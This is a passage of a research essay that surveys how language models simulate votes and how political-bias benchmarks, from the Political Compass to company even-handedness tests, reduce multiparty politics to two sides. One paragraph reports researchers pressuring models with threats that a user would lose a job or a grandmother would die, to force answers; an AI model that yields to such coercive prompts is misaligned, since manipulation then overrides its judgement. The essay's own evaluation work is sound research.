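Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on only 8, the opposite of GPT-5's pattern at the United Nations. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Swiss left-wing parties tend to recommend change, so a model that rejects nearly everything will seem to move right. GPT-5.4 and Claude voted yes about half the time, so a simple preference for yes or no can't explain their positions.

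GPT-5.4's agreement with the centre may come from remembering some of the results, since it voted with the eventual majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler argues that memory wouldn't explain this agreement, because a result doesn't reveal what any party recommended. But Die Mitte, the centre party, is usually on the winning side of Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results would often agree with it. Agreement with the public was not significantly lower on votes held after a model's release, whose results it couldn't have remembered, but there were only eight such votes for some models.

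Given the Swiss results, newer models may not repeat the left-wing agreement that Chen and colleagues found. The proposals differ as well as the models. Voters in a referendum decide on a specific law with known costs, while a parliamentary motion often calls only for the government to look into something.

### Simulating members of the European Parliament

Asking a model to vote as somebody else is a closer test of what it knows about parties. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had Llama and Qwen models play 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 votes from 2024. The prompt gave the member's name, country, national party and European group, along with anonymised speeches from the debate.

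The best model, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and always predicting the most common vote earns 0.666. It also correctly predicted a European group's majority position in 86 per cent of cases. A smaller Llama scored 0.681 when given only the member's name. Adding the national party raised this to 0.722, almost as high as with all the details together (0.728). The models have evidently learned something about what individual national parties want.

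Their predictions were best for the Social Democrats, the liberals of Renew and the Greens, and worst for the far left, the far right and the conservative ECR group. The far left and far right sometimes oppose the same proposal for opposite reasons, as they did with much of the EU's migration pact in 2024. A model that placed parties on a single left-right line would get the far left wrong on such votes, because it would predict that the far left votes with the centre-left. A single line would also miss disagreement over the EU itself, because by 2024, Rovny and colleagues report, parties' economic positions had effectively no correlation with their positions on European integration.

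But a single left-right scale doesn't explain the errors on the far right, whose votes a model using such a scale should predict easily. Llama's tendency to approve proposals explains both sets of errors. Llama predicted too many votes in favour, and the groups at the edges vote against proposals more often than the centre does. When it wasn't given a role to play, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals. Kreutner and colleagues take this as evidence of a centre-left leaning, because it matches the positions of the Social Democrats and Renew. But those groups belonged to the majority that passed most of the proposals, so a model with no leaning would match them too if it approved nearly everything.

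Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by testing five models on equal numbers of votes for and against. Each model read a member's speech and predicted that member's vote. The centre was again easier to predict than the edges, and the far right was easier than the far left. The difference between far right and far left is what we would expect if the models placed politicians on a single line, but far-right speakers may also be blunter. Naming the member's political group improved predictions most at the edges, so at least some of the errors came from missing information that a prompt can supply.

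None of these tests captures the bargaining in a multiparty parliament, where a party may accept a law it dislikes in return for one it wants. A model that can only answer "for" or "against" one text at a time cannot express such a deal. This limitation shows in abstentions, which are often strategic and which Kreutner and colleagues' best model almost never predicted.

Some newer simulations include more of the parliamentary process. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) builds party positions from discussions between simulated Swiss lawmakers. *PoliticalSim* (2026) has models act as party leaderships that set an official line on each bill, and as members who compete for committee seats. Its prompt tells each leadership which bloc the party belongs to, so if the simulated parties vote in blocs, the model may only be following the prompt.

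## Models predicting how people vote

Ordinary voters are harder to predict than members of parliament, who usually follow a party line. To test whether a language model can predict their votes, researchers give it the age, region, education and some political attitudes of one person who answered an election survey. They ask the model which party that person voted for and compare its prediction with the person's own answer. Repeating this for everyone in the survey produces a simulated electorate, which researchers call a silicon sample.

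Predicting how people vote is different from giving voting advice, because people don't always vote for the party that matches their views. For example, one respondent to the 2016 American election survey, an extremely conservative, strong Republican from Texas, reported voting for Hillary Clinton. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the hardest cases to predict, and nobody should expect a model to get it right.

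The method comes from the United States. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-3 answer as respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3's vote shares came close to the real ones, overall and in most demographic groups. But the choice was between two main candidates, and GPT-3 was told which party each respondent identified with. Predicting that a strong Republican voted for Donald Trump takes little knowledge of politics. The results are also less reliable than they first seemed. When Cummins reran part of the work on 500 of the respondents in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), the answers varied widely with the model and the settings.

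Tests on two-candidate races can't show whether a model reduces many parties to two, and there are still few tests in multiparty countries.

### The Czech election of 2021

In the most recent multiparty test, reported in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) described 3,880 Czech adults, in Czech, to four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The descriptions included details such as age, education, income and district, but not party identification or opinions on issues. For each person, the models gave a probability for each of eight parties or alliances and for "other", instead of picking one party. Neruda and colleagues added these probabilities up into national vote shares.

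The best models were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party, roughly as good as the last opinion polls. Giving all nine options an equal share would have been off by about 8 points. But the election result was in the training data, and when Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for it directly, the answer was off by only 0.5 points. Accurate totals are therefore weak evidence that a model can infer how Czechs vote.

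GPT-4o's predictions grouped the parties into the two real camps of 2021, when the main question was whether Andrej Babiš should stay in power. Where it predicted more support for SPOLU, a centre-right alliance, it also predicted more for the alliance of Pirates and Mayors (a correlation of 0.76). Predicted support for ANO, Babiš's populist party, rose with predicted support for the far-right Freedom and Direct Democracy (0.65) and the Communists (0.53).

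An American template probably wouldn't produce this grouping. Sorting the parties by American ideas of left and right would put the Communists with the Pirates and the far right with SPOLU. Age and education drive much of the pattern, and less educated Americans have also moved towards a populist right, so that part could have come from the United States. But nothing in American politics suggests that the Communists belong with the populist right.

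Neruda and colleagues did not score the individual predictions, so the models could have put most people in the correct political camp but chosen the wrong party for many of them.

### What counts as a good score in Germany

Ahnert and colleagues tested how well ten open models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families predicted individual survey respondents' votes in the German elections of 2017 and 2025. They compared the results with a lower limit, set by randomly shuffling the respondents' real answers, and an upper limit, set by a conventional statistical model trained on the survey data. The best language-model results came close to the upper limit in some of the surveys.

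The scores depended heavily on how the researchers obtained an answer. A common method is to read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the first fragment of its reply. When the model instead had to choose from a fixed list, the German scores rose by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for the American election. The apparent ignorance of German parties may therefore be partly a measurement problem.

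An older test, *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024), gave GPT-3.5 German-language descriptions of 1,905 respondents to a survey on the 2017 German election. The descriptions included party identification, left-right position and views on immigration and inequality. GPT-3.5 matched the reported vote in 46 per cent of cases, though raw accuracy means little by itself.

That would be terrible in a two-party race, but guessing is much harder with more parties. Somebody who guesses at random, in proportion to each party's share $p_i$, is right with probability

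$$\sum_i p_i^2 = \frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the effective number of parties. For the US House elected in 2026, where the seats are split roughly 60 to 40, this is 52 per cent. For the Dutch lower house elected in 2025, it is 12 per cent. For the German respondents, counting non-voters as a group of their own, it is 16 per cent. Always guessing the CDU/CSU, the largest party, would do better, at 27 per cent.

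A simple way to compare countries is to calculate how much of the distance between a baseline $b$ and perfect accuracy the model's accuracy $a$ covers:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

With a baseline of 27 per cent, GPT-3.5 scores 0.26. A model that correctly predicted 60 per cent of votes in an American race where the winner took 52 per cent would score only 0.17.

But GPT-3.5 falls short of a more demanding baseline, which predicts that everyone votes for the party they identify with and counts everyone without a party as an error. According to the survey's figures, this rule is right for about 55 per cent of respondents. GPT-3.5 had the same information in its prompt, so it would have done better by repeating the party's name. A regression model fitted to the survey was right for 62 per cent.

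The table compares GPT-3.5 with that regression for each group. The F1 score combines the share of a party's voters that the model correctly identifies with the share of its predictions for that party that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Group | Share of respondents | GPT-3.5 predicted | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 26.9% | About the right number | 0.62 | 0.73 |
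| SPD | 18.0% | About the right number | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Greens | 11.7% | Too many | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Non-voters | 10.6% | Too many | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| FDP | 10.3% | Too few | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Die Linke | 9.9% | Too many | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| AfD | 8.5% | Too few | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Small parties | 3.6% | Too few | 0.11 | 0.31 |

GPT-3.5's predictions did not favor the CDU/CSU and SPD at the expense of all other parties, as would be expected if it had treated Germany as a two-party system. The main problem seems to have been its reliance on party identification. Only about half of FDP and AfD voters identified with the party they chose, so the descriptions of the other half lacked the most useful clue. GPT-3.5 also missed that people who want less immigration are more likely to vote AfD, although its predictions did reflect that they rarely vote Green.

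Von der Heyde and colleagues suspected that models would project American conflicts onto Germany, partly because online discussion tends to reduce politics to two camps. They did not test this explanation, and their results can be explained without it.

### The right bloc but the wrong party

Neither accuracy nor a party's F1 score reveals where the missed voters went. Take an invented country with 100 voters and four parties, a large one and a small one on each side:

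| Actual vote | Predicted large left | Predicted small left | Predicted large right | Predicted small right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large left (30) | 27 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Small left (20) | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Large right (30) | 2 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Small right (20) | 2 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| **Total predicted** | **46** | **4** | **46** | **4** |

The model predicts the right party for 60 voters and the right bloc for 92. But its predictions reduce the country's effective number of parties from 3.8 to 2.3, and they are correct for only 3 of each small party's 20 voters. A different model, with errors spread across both blocs, could also predict the right party for 60 voters while getting every party's total exactly right, including the small parties' totals. It would predict the right bloc for only 76 voters.

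Both models have an overall accuracy of 60 per cent. A rule that was given each voter's side and always picked the larger party on that side would also score 60 per cent, even though it can't distinguish between parties on the same side. The models differ in their average F1 score across the four parties, because this measure gives small parties the same weight as large ones. The model in the table scores 0.48 and the other scores 0.60.

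Most of the errors in Gemini's German voting advice were also between parties in the same bloc, but Atkinson and Saproza found one exception, in which Gemini directed a significant number of SPD voters to the CDU/CSU.

Real voters also move mostly between neighbouring parties, so errors within a bloc are not by themselves a sign of compression. In the 2017 survey, 15 per cent of people who identified with the CDU/CSU voted for the FDP or AfD, and only about 5 per cent for the SPD, Greens or Die Linke. Any model that relies on party identification will therefore make most of its errors about these people within the right-wing bloc. Compression also requires the predictions for each side to be concentrated on one party, as they are in the table.

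### Differences between countries and languages

*United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) simulated the votes of about 26,000 people from all 27 member states in the 2024 European Parliament elections. The descriptions of these people came from an EU survey of the previous year, so there were no individual votes to check against, and the team compared predicted totals with the election results. The prompt listed each country's main parties, so a model didn't need to supply the names itself.

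GPT-4 Turbo correctly predicted the winner of the European elections in only 11 of the 27 countries, and its average error in party vote shares was between 7 and 15 points. It predicted average turnout of 83 per cent, but the real figure was 49. Its errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. In Germany it underestimated the far right, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024). Llama 3.1 made similar errors, while a small Mistral model mostly failed to produce usable predictions.

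Predictions were better for Western countries with widely used languages and worse for Eastern European countries, especially those with Slavic languages. Limited training data would explain this, but so would models applying a Western idea of left and right that fits Eastern European parties poorly. The predictions were even worse when the models had only demographic information and not attitudes.

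The team also compared English prompts with prompts in the national language. GPT-4 Turbo's party shares were more accurate with English prompts in Germany and Sweden and slightly less accurate in France and Poland. Llama generally did worse in the national language. The American-origin claim predicts more compression in English. These results offer it little support, but they are not much evidence against it either, because a model can get vote shares wrong without reducing the number of parties.

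Some tests reduce multiparty elections to a choice between two candidates. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) covers ten countries and offers the model one left-wing and one right-wing candidate in each. The Dutch choice is between Jesse Klaver and Geert Wilders. The Spanish one is between Pedro Sánchez and Santiago Abascal of Vox, which leaves out the PP, Spain's largest party on the right. This design can measure whether a model leans left, but it can't show whether the model itself would reduce the election to two sides, because the researchers have already done so.

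### Too little variety or two poles?

Parties can disappear from a simulated electorate even if the model doesn't divide politics into left and right. If the model always predicts the most likely party, it gives that party the votes of everyone who fits the same description, and the other parties get none of them. Voting advice that must name a single party has the same effect.

This loss of variety also occurs in American simulations. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, found that simulated Americans gave realistic answers on average, but their answers varied much less than those of real Americans. Nearly half of the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their answers differed significantly from those in the real survey, and about a third of the ones that differed ran in the opposite direction. *LLM Generated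 Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports a more extreme case in simulations of the 2024 presidential election. The more detail Llama 3.1 added to the descriptions of voters, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until every state voted Democratic.

Newer models still have this problem. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on American respondents, and found that making individual predictions more accurate could make the overall distribution less realistic. All three models also made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats on a question about vaccine safety. Too little variety or larger errors for one side in a simulation of Germany or the Netherlands are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of two-party assumptions.

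When a model's predictions lose variety, each group's most likely party gains predicted votes, wherever that party stands. A pull towards two poles should instead add predicted votes to one party on each side, even among groups whose most likely choice is a party in the centre.

The best German evidence for such a pull comes from *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o and small Llama models on the 2017 election. GPT-4o predicted too many votes for both Die Linke and the AfD, the parties at the two ends of the left-right spectrum. The models exaggerated these parties' support more when the voter descriptions left out party identification. Without that information, a model may fall back on the person's left-right position, which would explain the larger error. The name "Die Linke" may also contribute, since it means "The Left".

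The pull in both directions may not be real. The larger of the Llama models heavily overpredicted Die Linke in particular, which looks more like a lean to the left. GPT-3.5 had predicted too few AfD voters for the same election, so the error isn't consistent across language models. Holtdirk and colleagues also took their predictions from the first fragment of the answer, a method Ahnert and colleagues recommend against. Even if the pull is real, it doesn't resemble the American party system, where the two largest parties dominate. The two-candidate race in Kang's South Korean simulation was closer to that, at least before Kang reworded the prompt.

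Research in Brazil provides some evidence that models can do more than sort voters into two sides. Gudiño-Rosero had six models predict which of two policy proposals a person would prefer, using proposals from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. Their predictions were compared with a "bundle rule", which treats politics as strictly two-sided by assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposal and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, for example, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model at least 80 per cent. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do. However, they had received extra training on Brazilians' answers, so they may have learned these distinctions from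 those answers rather than from their original training text.

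## Questionnaires and neutrality tests with only two sides

Several of the best-known tests of political bias resemble a milder version of the choice between Jesse Klaver and Geert Wilders, because they report a model's politics as a position between two poles or a balance between two opposing requests. Their results would look two-sided even for a model that knew all fifteen Dutch parties perfectly, so some of the apparent compression into two sides may come from the tests themselves.

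### The Political Compass

Researchers have often given models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the user must choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". There is no neutral option. The website then adds up the answers twice, with different weights:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{62} w_i a_i \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{62} v_i a_i$$

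Here $a_i$ is the numerical answer to proposition $i$, and $w_i$ and $v_i$ are that proposition's weights on the two axes. The result $x$ is a position from economic left to right, and $y$ is a position from libertarian to authoritarian.

Each of the roughly $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to fill in the questionnaire gives a point on the map, so even random answers produce one. A model that had never encountered the name of a Dutch party would also get a point, because none of the propositions mentions a Dutch party.

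The Political Compass separates economics from culture, which makes it less crude than a single left-right line. But it has no axis for Catalan independence or European integration.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed in an early critique, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), how much the results depend on the procedure. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had pushed models to pick one of the four answers. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the one that answered most often, a version of Mistral, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

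They then read 100 of the invalid answers. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. Arguing for both sides is a good response to a contested proposition, but the Compass cannot record it. Their own categories also allowed for only two sides, so an answer that set out four different views would probably have counted as "both sides".

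To get valid answers, Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful prompts, including one that said the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with such prompts, GPT-4 almost never did, and Llama 2 stopped giving valid answers once the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

Small changes in wording also moved the models' positions considerably. Across ten versions of the opening question, GPT-3.5's position ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a distance of 3.0 on a map 20 points wide. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Röttger and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's overall shift is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's map for the 2020 election. The Compass's placement of the two candidates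 less than three points apart is also odd, given how bitterly divided the country is.

However, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the two models in the wording test, stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map throughout. This supports *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which concedes that the Compass simplifies political beliefs but defends it as a consistent way to compare many models. The paper also cites David Rozado's earlier finding that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. This is a fair defence of claims about which way a model leans, but it doesn't help with the number of parties, because questionnaires that all reduce a model to a point on a map share the same limitation.

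In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) used the Compass to evaluate models across 50 countries and 33 languages, with human translations adapted to local culture. They found that a model's position varied with the language. They admit that the Compass's two axes may miss political dimensions that matter outside the West.

They also adjusted two small models internally to move their answers towards zero, the middle of the website's map, which they treat as neutral. But in 2020 the website placed both Biden and Trump in the authoritarian-right quarter, so a model at zero would have been to the left of both main American candidates. The same point could be near a large party in one country and far from every party in another. Adjusting a model this way makes it neutral between the poles of a questionnaire, but nobody has checked whether the model is fair to the parties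 that people can vote for.

### Scoring a model against each party

Researchers can avoid the axes by using voting aids, in which every party has already responded to the same statements. They can give a model those statements and count how often it agrees with each party, as the Leiden student did with StemWijzer in 2023.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, the most careful early version, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 statements from voting aids in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland, all for elections between 2021 and 2023. To test whether a model's answers were stable, they paraphrased each statement, negated it, replaced it with its opposite, swapped the order of the answer options and sampled 30 answers to every prompt. A model that supports both raising the minimum wage and not raising it is responding to the wording, so they excluded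 statements that drew inconsistent answers when they assessed the model's politics.

Larger models gave more stable answers and agreed more with left-leaning parties. They favoured environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society, but tended to support law and order, which Ceron and colleagues class as right-wing. They had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. A single left-right score would have hidden this mixture, because the law-and-order answers would have offset some of the left-leaning ones and made the models look slightly more moderate.

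The finding on law and order is not very secure. Three annotators sorted the statements into eight policy categories taken from a Swiss voting aid, and they agreed least on law and order. The models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are also old, and they received the statements in English translation. Still, 46 of the 239 statements, nearly a fifth, didn't fit any of the eight categories, and two axes are unlikely to do better.

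Even when a test scores each party separately, the results can look as if there were only two sides. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, models responded to the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 German election. Their average agreement was above 75 per cent with the Greens, Die Linke and the SPD, and much lower with the CDU, FDP and AfD. DeepSeek V3's agreement with the centre-left parties reached 85 per cent.

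These high scores come largely from agreement on the same statements. If a model agrees with each of two parties on 85 per cent of the statements, the two parties must agree with each other on at least 70 per cent. A model that matches one German party of the left will therefore match parties close to it fairly well. The division into two groups comes partly from how German parties answer the questionnaire, and it would appear even if the model had no information about them.

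Like votes on parliamentary motions, though, these questionnaires measure a model's own opinions, not which parties it would name to a voter.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

AI companies have mostly moved away from multiple-choice questionnaires. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* explains that most users don't ask ChatGPT to choose an option in a political compass test. The companies' own tests use realistic requests, which is a clear improvement, but they rely on American politics to define the sides.

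Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an even-handedness test, which checks whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides alike. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story. One pair is about Democratic and Republican health care policies.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades whether one of the two responses is better or both are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's technical notes, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The score is the percentage of even-handed pairs.

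| Model | Even-handed pairs, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison is not entirely fair because the Claude models had Anthropic's standing instructions for its chatbot, which include being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. The choice of grader seems to matter less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of the pairs, but most pairs were even-handed, so two graders that nearly always answered "even-handed" would agree most of the time anyway.

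Anthropic has kept using the same 1,350 pairs, and in April 2026 it reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 98.3 per cent without standing instructions, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. The score rose mainly because the model responded more fairly when asked to write funny stories with a political point or to persuade the user. Scores this high leave little room for improvement on American topics, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it had not assessed performance in other countries.

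For its October 2025 test, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five for each topic: strongly worded liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and strongly worded conservative. On immigration, the mildly conservative prompt asks about the costs of an open border with Mexico, and the strongly worded conservative one describes the country as being invaded. The five prompts differ in degree, but they all fall on a single scale from liberal to conservative.

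A grader model then checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one perspective at the expense of others, and refusing without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 (no bias) to 1. Among older models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity the most.

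OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. But most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1 per cent of the political answers could show bias under the same estimate.

### Four parties and one pair of prompts

A pair of opposing prompts about military aid to Ukraine, a prominent issue before the German election of February 2025, would leave out differences between the parties. The CDU/CSU's candidate, Friedrich Merz, wanted to keep arming Ukraine and was willing to send Taurus cruise missiles. The SPD supported weapons deliveries but ruled out the Taurus. Die Linke opposed sending weapons but accepted targeted sanctions against Russia, while the AfD wanted to end both the deliveries and the sanctions.

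| Party | Send weapons? | Send Taurus missiles? | Keep some sanctions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SPD | Yes | No | Yes |
| Die Linke | No | No | Yes |
| AfD | No | No | No |

Suppose a model taking a test in Anthropic's format must argue first that Germany should keep arming Ukraine, and then that it should stop. The CDU/CSU and the SPD would be on the first side, and Die Linke and the AfD on the second. The model could write the second essay entirely from the AfD's point of view, with cheap Russian gas as its main argument, and get full marks for even-handedness. The score would not show that the essay left out Die Linke's argument for combining sanctions with diplomacy.

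Changing the question doesn't solve the problem. A pair about the Taurus separates the CDU/CSU from the other three parties, and a pair about sanctions separates the AfD. The four parties can be ordered from most to least support for Ukraine, but the parties at the two ends, the CDU/CSU and the AfD, are both on the right of German politics. A liberal-to-conservative scale like OpenAI's couldn't sensibly place the SPD or Die Linke between them.

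A single Wahl-O-Mat statement also splits the parties into only two or three groups, but a voting aid combines the answers to many statements. In principle, four yes-or-no statements are enough to give each of fifteen parties a different set of answers.

The Dutch regulator's test suggests that an even-handedness score reveals little about how a chatbot treats more than two parties. Gemini and Grok were among the four chatbots that, taken together, heavily favoured the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA in October 2025. A month later, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had the two highest scores on Anthropic's even-handedness test. The results can't be compared directly, because the regulator didn't publish results for each chatbot and may have tested different versions. But they are compatible, because a chatbot that treats the left's favourite and the right's favourite equally well can pass a two-sided test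 and still almost never recommend the CDA.

None of the tests covers coalitions either. They score a model's opinions, helpfulness and tone, but not what it says about which parties could govern together.

### Where two sides fit

A scale with two sides is enough for most American elections. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from a Princeton University audit of ChatGPT in the last days before the midterms. The audit involved 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each user asked ChatGPT the same questions through their own account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two models rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

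With memory on, answers moved very slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Some answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright endorsement.

The scale works because nearly every voter in these races was choosing between a Democrat and a Republican, so an answer rated 0 usually favours nobody. An answer that favoured an independent would have no proper place on it. On a Dutch version running from −3 for GroenLinks-PvdA to +3 for the PVV, an answer that tells the user to vote CDA would probably get a 0, the same as an answer that recommends no party. ChatGPT could therefore push every CDA voter further towards the CDA without the audit detecting any effect.

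A two-sided test also suits a war between two countries. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the countries' names. They compared 5,600 pairs of prompts across seven models. A grader rated how differently a model treated the two countries on five measures, such as loaded language and how it assigned blame, for a total score between 0 and 15.

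The averages ranged from 2.87 to 4.96 for countries in conflict or political tension. But two long answers always differ a little, so the study also included pairs of fictional countries and real countries with no recent conflict. Every model was less consistent about the countries in conflict or tension, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. Without this comparison, ordinary variation between answers could be mistaken for bias. Any test that swaps party names carries the same risk.

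In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud and colleagues write that earlier work leaves it unclear whether political bias appears systematically in comparisons between parties and between countries. Their experiment compares only countries, not parties within a country or across countries.

### The case for two-sided tests

There are good practical reasons to use only two sides. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, so it requires 2,700 responses from each model. With fifteen Dutch parties, it would require 20,250 responses, and a grader that compared every party with every other would have to judge 141,750 pairs of responses instead of 1,350. Someone would also have to work out what each party thinks about 150 topics, and some parties have no position on many of them.

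Two-sided tests are also easy to repeat. Republicans and Democrats will still be the two sides at the next American election, so a company can use the same prompts for several years to compare its models over time. The comparison still isn't perfect. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, a small change in its grading software slightly altered the scores of earlier models. Questionnaires that compare parties go out of date much faster. The German statements in Ceron and colleagues' collection come from the 2021 election, so the collection has no answers from the BSW, which was founded later.

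The companies also had reason to begin with the United States, which is their home market and probably their most valuable one. The 2025 executive order against "woke AI" gave them another reason to check whether their models were fair to conservatives.

Such a test also catches bias that counting parties would miss. A chatbot could give all fifteen Dutch parties equal space, making the effective number of parties 15, and still describe the PVV's plans with contempt. Comparing its answers about the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA would reveal the contempt.

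This defence holds as long as the companies treat the scores as results about American politics. Anthropic did so when it published its test. OpenAI went further and took early results from other regions as a sign that its framework "generalizes globally". It found that its list of five faults, such as stating opinions or amplifying the user's view, was consistent across regions. Those faults can occur in any country, but they concern how an answer treats a political view, so the list doesn't specify which views a complete answer should include.

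Uneven coverage, one of the five, could catch a German answer that leaves out the BSW, but only if the grader checks for the BSW, which a grader working from American examples is unlikely to do. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the 2025 test and adds no scores for other countries, though it describes the company's preparations for the election in Brazil, where far more than two parties sit in Congress.

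## Tests of where the pattern comes from

A test with only two sides can make any model look two-sided, but that doesn't explain why chatbots almost never recommended the CDA to Dutch voters who agreed with it on everything. To find out whether American text causes such errors, researchers need to compare models trained on different amounts of it, or answers that draw on different amounts.

### How American is the training text?

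Open collections of training text suggest how much English outweighs other languages. FineWeb, a filtered copy of the public web, contains more than 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of English, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, has more than 3 trillion words. If a word takes 1.5 to 2 tokens, English makes up roughly three-quarters of the combined total. Developers choose their own mixture, so the English share can be higher. Nayeem and Rafiei note that it was nearly 90 per cent for Claude 2.

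Most of this English uses American spelling. In six pretraining collections, Nayeem and Rafiei found the American form of words like "color" in 73 to 87 per cent of cases. In 21 public post-training datasets, the American share was 76 per cent, counting both spelling and vocabulary, and it rose to 87 per cent in the data that teaches models to prefer safe answers. So the material that shapes how a model handles sensitive subjects is, if anything, more American than the web text.

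*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* measures political content directly in samples of the English training text of three open model families. A classifier labelled an average of 5.4 per cent of pretraining documents and about 2.5 per cent of post-training documents as left-leaning or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3.

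If Llama 2's English training text was similar, nearly 5 per cent of all its training data was English text that took a political side. That is about forty times the share that was Dutch text on any subject.

The slanted documents also focused heavily on American subjects. The researchers sorted a sample into topics and listed keywords for 30 of the topics. The keywords cover Trump, Obama, Clinton, net neutrality, gun laws and farming in California. The only party from outside the United States among them is India's governing BJP; Britain's Labour and Conservative parties do not appear.

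But the classifier could recognise only two sides. Its instructions defined left as a bias towards "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and right as a bias towards "Republican/conservative viewpoints", and gave "death tax" and "estate tax" as examples of partisan vocabulary. An article arguing for Christian democracy would have had to be labelled left, right or neutral. The audit can therefore measure a slant in the training text but not how many parties the text describes.

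The strong correlation between the policy stances in the data and those of the models is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is based on only eight policy issues, and the stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

Outsiders can't repeat these measurements for ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Le Chat, the chatbots in the first Dutch test, because their developers keep the training text secret. The open collections make the American-origin claim plausible but don't show that American text affects how many parties a model recommends.

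### The language of the question

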